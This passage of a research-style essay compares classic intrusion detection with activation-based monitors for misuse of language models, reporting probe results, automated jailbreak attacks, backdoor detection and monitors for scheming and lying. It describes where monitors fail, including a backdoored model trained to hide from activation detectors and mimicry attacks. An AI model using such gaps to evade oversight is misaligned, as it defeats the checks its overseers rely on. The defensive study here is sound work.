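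On samples from outside collections, the tool's rules caught 97% of conversations with political risks, an average of 94.5% of hate speech and, as mentioned earlier, 76% of phishing. These rates are fine for a first draft, but they don't show how many harmless conversations a rule would flag. SuriCap's participants also wrote rules that looked finished until the hidden tests revealed what the rules missed. When a tool can draft rules in minutes, most of the work is therefore in testing them.

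The last step depends on whether the rule needs a new element. Suppose scammers start using threats to demand payment for fake parking fines. GAVEL already has elements for threats and payment tools, so an operator could combine them and start testing the same day. But none of the 23 elements describes writing scripts for cloned voices. A rule for that would need a new element, and every owner would have to retrain their detector before using it. An operator who retrains once a month would wait about two weeks on average after a new element comes out, plus testing time.

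### Training on a handful of examples

When a new kind of misuse appears, an operator may have only a few real examples of it but millions of harmless conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the harmless examples can make up for the shortage. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers, using between 1 and 10 examples of spam or dishonesty. Some probes had an equal number of negative examples, and others had hundreds or more.

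The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probes caught 9 percentage points more of the spam and 3 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 or more positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

The benefit was also fairly specific to the kind of text. Probes trained on emails with the extra negatives did 3 points worse at catching spam in text messages at the same false-positive rate. An operator may therefore need harmless examples from its own service, which a shared library can't easily supply.

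Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing them ten- or twentyfold reduced accuracy, apparently because the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style. GAVEL relies entirely on machine-written texts, so it may have a milder form of this problem, which could help explain the weaker result on outside phishing data.

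These results are encouraging for a first response to new misuse, but they mostly show that one training method beats another. That doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on three positive examples is good enough to use. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model. A request to scan a network for weaknesses can be harmless or criminal depending on who owns the network, and a handful of examples can't cover many such differences.

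### Training on a million

Reflection AI used far more data for its Iris Cyber Probe, which detects people using the company's Beam model for cyberattacks. It trained the probe on 1,041,072 labelled chunks, about 234,000 of them harmful (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). Each chunk was a single request, action or explanation within a conversation. A language model assigned the labels by answering a series of questions about Reflection's policy, and left a chunk unlabelled if the answers didn't determine a label.

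The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, while the best of three language models that read the text caught 72.7%. The probe's threshold was chosen to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, and on the test set it flagged 5.4%. On ordinary programming sessions, it flagged only 0.56%.

A stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of the difficult harmless conversations, reduced the share of harmful chunks caught to 65%. An operator can therefore reach the 93.1% only if they can handle the additional false alarms.

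The probe kept improving with more data, with no clear levelling off at a million chunks. A probe trained on a handful of examples is still useful at an earlier stage. An operator could train a rough probe on the first few cases, use it only to find similar conversations for people to review, and add those to the training data. After several rounds, the probe might be accurate enough to interrupt users.

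Reflection built an automated attacker that tries to get Beam to do something harmful, observes the response and changes its approach. Given up to 256 attempts per objective, the attacker succeeded on 84 of 100 harmful objectives. Such software can shorten the first step, because the operator finds a weakness before a criminal does, but only for kinds of misuse that somebody thought to list.

However, the synthetic conversations were easier to judge than the ones from deployment:

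| Source of the test conversations | Threshold | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | Strict | 92% | 0.2% |
| Deployment | Strict | 73% | 1.3% |
| Automated attacks | Looser | 98% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | Looser | 93% | 6.9% |

At the strict threshold, the probe missed 8% of harmful synthetic conversations and 27% of harmful ones from deployment. It also raised about six times as many false alarms on the deployment data. Results on synthetic conversations, including GAVEL's, may therefore be considerably better than operators should expect in practice.

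### Why operators might not share

More than half of the conversations in Reflection's training data came from deployment. Only operators have such data, and they have good reasons not to share it. The conversations can contain users' private information and working instructions for attacks. They also cost money to label, and competitors would benefit from them.

Outsiders can read the activations of some models. According to FutureSearch, Reflection released Beam's weights on October 16, 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use them. A volunteer with enough computing power can therefore run Beam, read its activations and train a detector. With a closed model, only the company that runs it can do this.

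Intrusion detection rules and activation rules also differ in who benefits from them. A bank that installs Suricata protects its own network, so it has a direct reason to pay for rules or help improve them. An AI company that installs a rule against tax scams mostly protects strangers who receive the messages. It may still want to avoid bad publicity or legal trouble, but these are weaker reasons to pay for faster rules. They also give it little reason to help a competitor block the same scammers, because its own problem ends when the scammers move to the competitor's model.

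Operators have more incentive to write and share rules when misuse harms them, for instance when users trick a shop's chatbot into approving false refunds. Shops with similar chatbots all want to prevent this and gain little by keeping the rule secret. For scams against the public, the money to write rules may have to come from governments, or from business customers whose contracts require monitoring.

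GAVEL's open collection starts with nine rules, while Sigma had 3,921 in April 2026. Companies that run the same open model seem the most likely to maintain a collection like GAVEL's, because they could share trained detectors as well as texts. One company could train a detector and test it thoroughly, and the others could install it as long as they hadn't fine-tuned the model. Each would only have to set its own thresholds, and if one reported a false alarm, the others could reproduce it.

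## Anomaly and behaviour detection as the alternative

However quickly people write and share rules, they can't write one against a new attack until someone notices it. Anomaly detection avoids this wait by describing normal activity instead of the attack and flagging whatever doesn't fit.

### Learning what is normal

Dorothy Denning set out the approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that people who break into a computer use it abnormally, so a record of ordinary use should help expose even attacks that nobody has described. Her model keeps a profile of each user's normal behaviour, including how often they log in, and compares new activity with it.

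One of her tests flags any value more than *d* standard deviations from the average. If someone logs in 5 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and *d* is 4, the alarm goes off above 13 logins. At most 1/*d*² of the values can lie that far out, however the data are distributed, which is about 6% here. If the data follow a normal curve, the share is below 0.01%. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how ordinary activity is distributed, which the operator rarely knows in advance.

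Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people, because a program's behaviour is more stable. They recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. In their toy example, a program normally makes these eight calls:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

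The method notes which calls come one, two and three places after each call:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now suppose the fourth call in a later run is `open` instead of `mmap`:

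`open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

Four pairs in this run are missing from the table. The first `open` has another `open` three places later, and `read` has an `open` two places later. The new `open` has an `open` directly after it and `getrlimit` two places after it. Eight calls contain 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 pairs that are up to three places apart, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

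Forrest and colleagues built a table like this for sendmail, a program that delivers email, using 112 test messages that produced over 1.5 million system calls. The table needed only about 1,500 entries. They then ran several attacks and compared the calls with the table, using a window of six calls:

| What happened | Mismatches | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that adds text to a protected file | 95 | 4.1% |
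| An attack that overwrites part of the running program (four runs) | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| An attack through an old mail address called "decode" | 24 | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| A forwarding loop, with no attacker involved | 58 | 1.8% |

In the forwarding loop, two addresses kept sending the same message to each other. This mistake produced a higher mismatch rate than the "decode" attack and one run of the overwriting attack, so a threshold high enough to ignore the loop would have missed both. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for real mail, because Forrest and colleagues wrote the normal messages themselves and added every mismatch from those messages to the table.

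The method ignores the details of each call, such as which file a program opens. David Wagner and Paolo Soto exploited this in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) by adding calls that had no effect to an attack, until every short sequence of calls looked normal. Forrest and colleagues had also warned that their method would probably miss an intruder who used someone else's account, because the programs would run as usual.

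### Why it worked poorly on live networks

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but hardly anyone used them in practice. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and must treat everything else as suspect. This works only if the training data cover nearly all harmless activity.

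That is almost impossible on live networks, because traffic volume and the mix of programs vary enormously within a few hours, even on one network. Daily totals are steadier, but a small attack can go unnoticed in them.

Errors also do more harm than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Axelsson had shown that the rarity of attacks makes false alarms a bigger problem.

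Sommer and Paxson also object that anomaly alerts are harder for analysts to act on. When the OpenVAS rule fires, the analyst knows which scanner to look for. An anomaly alert may show only that a computer sent ten times as much data as usual, and the analyst has to find out whether someone stole a database or installed a backup program.

Later reviews suggest that researchers were slow to fix these problems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that each made at least three of ten common mistakes, such as using unrepresentative data. Long and Evans cite similar work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found that tests of learned detectors often ignore the constraints that real companies face.

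The more successful replies have narrower aims. AMIDES looks only for attacks that resemble an existing Sigma rule. It can therefore explain an alert by naming the rule, but someone had to write that rule first. DeepCASE learns which alerts belong together and groups them so that analysts can examine a series of events at once. This makes the output of rules easier to use but doesn't replace the rules.

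### Describing actions instead of code

Behavioural detection on endpoints (laptops, servers and other individual computers) is a different step away from signatures. It looks at what a program does rather than at its bytes, but someone usually still has to describe the harmful action in advance. Take malware that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom:

| Approach | What the defender needs | When it raises an alert |
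|---|---|---|
| Signature | Bytes from a known copy | A file contains those bytes |
| Behavioural rule | A description of the harmful action | One program overwrites hundreds of documents in a minute |
| Anomaly detection | Records of normal activity | A computer overwrites far more documents than it usually does |

Forrest and colleagues also monitored behaviour, but what they described was the normal behaviour, which makes their method anomaly detection.

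Many behavioural rules look much like signatures. Long and Evans give a Splunk rule that fires when a Linux command contains `sudo` or `su` followed by a space. These commands let someone act with another user's rights, usually the administrator's. The rule describes an action that many attackers need, but administrators also perform it all day.

One branch of a Sigma rule against disguised PowerShell commands requires both `-e`, which tells PowerShell that an encoded command follows, and the letters `JAB`. An encoded script starts with these letters if the original begins with a dollar sign and a letter, as many scripts do. An attacker can evade this branch by starting the script with something else.

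Behavioural detection therefore changed what people wrote rules about, and CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update was to behavioural rules. Long and Evans wrote in 2026 that rule-based systems "remain dominant in practice", because people can read the rules and adjust them a little at a time. Teuwen and Zambon had a similar impression in 2025. Neither paper includes a survey of SOCs, so these are informed opinions. They fit the edit histories, which show a surge in changes to Splunk's rules around 2025. If anomaly detection were replacing rules, Splunk, which sells security software, would have little reason to put more work into its rules.

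The two approaches have coexisted from the beginning. According to *A Historical Perspective*, IDES was the first system to combine statistics and rules in one application. The US Navy began funding its first prototype in 1985. Forrest and colleagues likewise suggested adding stored signatures of known intrusions to their method. Security teams have used anomaly detection to supplement their rules for 40 years.

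### Are activation rules signatures?

GAVEL's rule against tax scams describes what a model does, so it is best classed as a behavioural rule, like the one about overwritten documents. But it shares the main limitation of signatures, that someone has to think of the harm first. Suppose a user asks a model how to turn an elderly relative against the rest of the family and get into the will. None of GAVEL's nine rules describes this. One might still fire by accident. For instance, if the model builds trust and gives instructions, the reviewer might get an alert about a romance scam. More accurate detectors for the 23 elements wouldn't help, because GAVEL would still have no rule for this harm.

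Activation rules will be harder to debug than most endpoint rules. Anyone can see that the PowerShell rule missed a command because `JAB` wasn't in it, but when GAVEL misses a threat, the text of the rule doesn't show why, since a trained classifier decides what counts as a threat.

### Anomaly detection on activations

An anomaly detector might cover harms that nobody has listed. Many attempts to build one use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average relative to normal variation. Suppose two activations vary independently on harmless text, both with an average of 0 but with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A text with activations (10, 0) is then 1 unit from the average and a text with (0, 5) is 5 units away, although the second text is closer in ordinary distance.

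Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this distance and many alternatives on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group (such as "Alice") and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another (such as "Bob"). The detectors had to detect when a model was using the shortcut.

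The trusted data, which defined normal, consisted of easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with other names from both groups. A good detector therefore had to accept harder questions and unfamiliar names as normal but still flag the faulty reasoning. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five kinds) | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
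| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42* |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

*Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

The starred results don't count against the detectors, since there was no odd behaviour to find. But Llama did use the shortcut on populations and sentiment, and the detectors did no better than chance. (The population data had another flaw: the easy and hard questions had opposite answers.)

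Some of the good results may also be misleading. On one kind of arithmetic, detectors scored 0.88 on Mistral even though the model had barely learned the shortcut, so the detectors were probably picking up something else. Names are a likely candidate, because in the original version of the dataset every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob". When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection got worse on most tasks, often by a lot.

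Using several detectors wouldn't have helped much. The scores of three quite different methods that read activations correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the methods mostly succeeded and failed together. Methods that estimate how each part of the model affects its answer were more independent, but simply combining them with the activations didn't improve results.

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better figures for a detector called AbnorDetector, with average accuracies of 97% on jailbreaks, 92% on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and 83% on false statements. AbnorDetector selects the layers where normal and abnormal examples differ most, measures how many neurons are active there and how strongly, and trains a classifier on examples of both kinds. It is a probe with carefully chosen inputs, not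 an anomaly detector in Denning's sense, because like other probes it needs examples of the harm.

### Results from 2026

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, did train detectors on harmless data alone. The simpler of their two methods has four steps:

1. Run about 206,000 harmless examples through the model and use a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features.
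2. Sort the examples into clusters with similar features and compute the average of each cluster.
3. Keep only the features that are most often active on harmless text.
4. Score each new text by its distance from the nearest cluster's average, using only those features.

The table compares both methods and five older anomaly detectors with an ordinary probe trained on harmful examples. It shows the share of harmful cases each detector caught when it flagged 5% of harmless ones.

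| Model | Probe trained on harmful examples | Best anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 88% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 96% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95% | 73% |

On Llama 3, the best anomaly detector caught half as many harmful cases as the probe, although its AUROC was nearly as high (0.94 versus 0.97).

This comparison favours the probe, which had seen labelled examples of harm. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models (language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe) on a deliberately narrow dataset, then tested them on seven kinds of failure they had not seen, including flattery, scheming and lying about failed software commands. The guard model alone caught 39% of failures on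 average. Adding two anomaly detectors, one that used activations and one that measured how surprising the text was, raised this to 45%. That was a larger gain than from a guard model 20 times the size, but the combination still missed more than half of the failures.

Part of the reason may be that harmful text often isn't unusual. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that learns normal processing from 200 examples. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it caught 84.5% of jailbreaks that end in a string of gibberish but only 65% of plainly worded harmful requests. On Llama 3, it caught 27% of the plain requests. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, it caught 99% of the gibberish jailbreaks and 92% of the plain requests, so harmful content may be easier to separate from normal text in larger models.

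In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a model's losses instead of its activations to detect anomalies. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the altered model. If the model produces two answers in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose three changes raise the loss on a trusted example by 1, 2 and 3. If they raise the loss on a new answer by 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 and the answer looks normal. If they raise it by 3, 1 and 3, the correlation is 0, and the model may have produced the answer in a different way.

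In one test, a model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 on this backdoor, and the new method had 0.98. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations. However, these tests used backdoors that the researchers had planted in small models. The method also takes far more computation than reading activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

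### What an anomaly layer would add, and its price

Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and no rule covers 20 of those. An anomaly detector that performed as well as the best one did on Llama 3 would catch about 9 of the 20 and raise about 50,000 false alarms. That is over 5,000 false alarms for each additional harmful conversation caught, not counting any caused by changes in what harmless users do.

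Such changes can make detection much less accurate. Chen and colleagues tested their simpler method on two kinds of harmless text that were missing from its training data, everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help. AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and on three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the method generally rated harmful text as more normal than harmless text. The false-positive rate ranged from 12% to 92%. Feng and colleagues had a similar result with harmless conversations translated into Swahili, 98.4% of which set off false alarms.

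Both problems could be repaired with little data. Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili samples, and the false-positive rate fell to 7.6%. Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, which brought AUROC to at least 0.96 and false positives to about 4% or less. But the second repair requires labelled examples of harm, which anomaly detection was supposed to avoid. An unfamiliar harm might also fall into a cluster that the adjustment has marked as harmless.

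Tests that use only ordinary harmless prompts can hide these false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares activation monitors with a model's own refusals. The monitors did no better than the refusals when both had the same false-alarm rate on disguised harmless prompts. When the threshold was set on plain harmless prompts instead, a probe flagged 72% to 79% of the disguised harmful prompts that the model had answered, which made it look like a large gain in safety. People also disguise harmless requests, for example as fiction, and an anomaly detector is especially likely to flag these requests.

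An anomaly layer would therefore make a poor alarm, but it could help people find missing rules. Reviewers could sort unusual conversations into groups and read a few from each instead of investigating every one. Grouping should help because repeated misuse of the same kind tends to produce similar activations. In Keenan and colleagues' tests on image models, comparing all the suspicious cases with one another improved the average defence score from 0.93 to 0.97. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, the best average AUROC on Mistral rose from 0.85 to 0.94 when detectors could use a batch of unlabelled test data.

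If a group of conversations turned out to be a new scam, reviewers could write a rule for it, and if it came from a class of Swahili-speaking students, they could add examples to the data that define normal use. This review would shorten the time it takes to notice a new kind of misuse, which faster rule-writing can't do. It wouldn't help with harm that occurs only once or looks like ordinary use. Reviewers would also have to check what they add to the normal data, because an attacker could send many slightly odd conversations to make a later attack look familiar.

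A shared library could distribute anomaly detection software and test sets, but not a profile of normal behaviour. Forrest and colleagues expected each site to build its own profile. Each chatbot operator would also have to build one and rebuild it after every model update, which takes computing time but no new labels.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a detector that does not need to be rebuilt when the chatbot is updated. It learns what safe text looks like from the outputs of three separate models that convert text into lists of numbers, and updating the chatbot does not change those numbers for the same text. However, because the detector uses only the text, it may miss misuse that is visible only in the activations.
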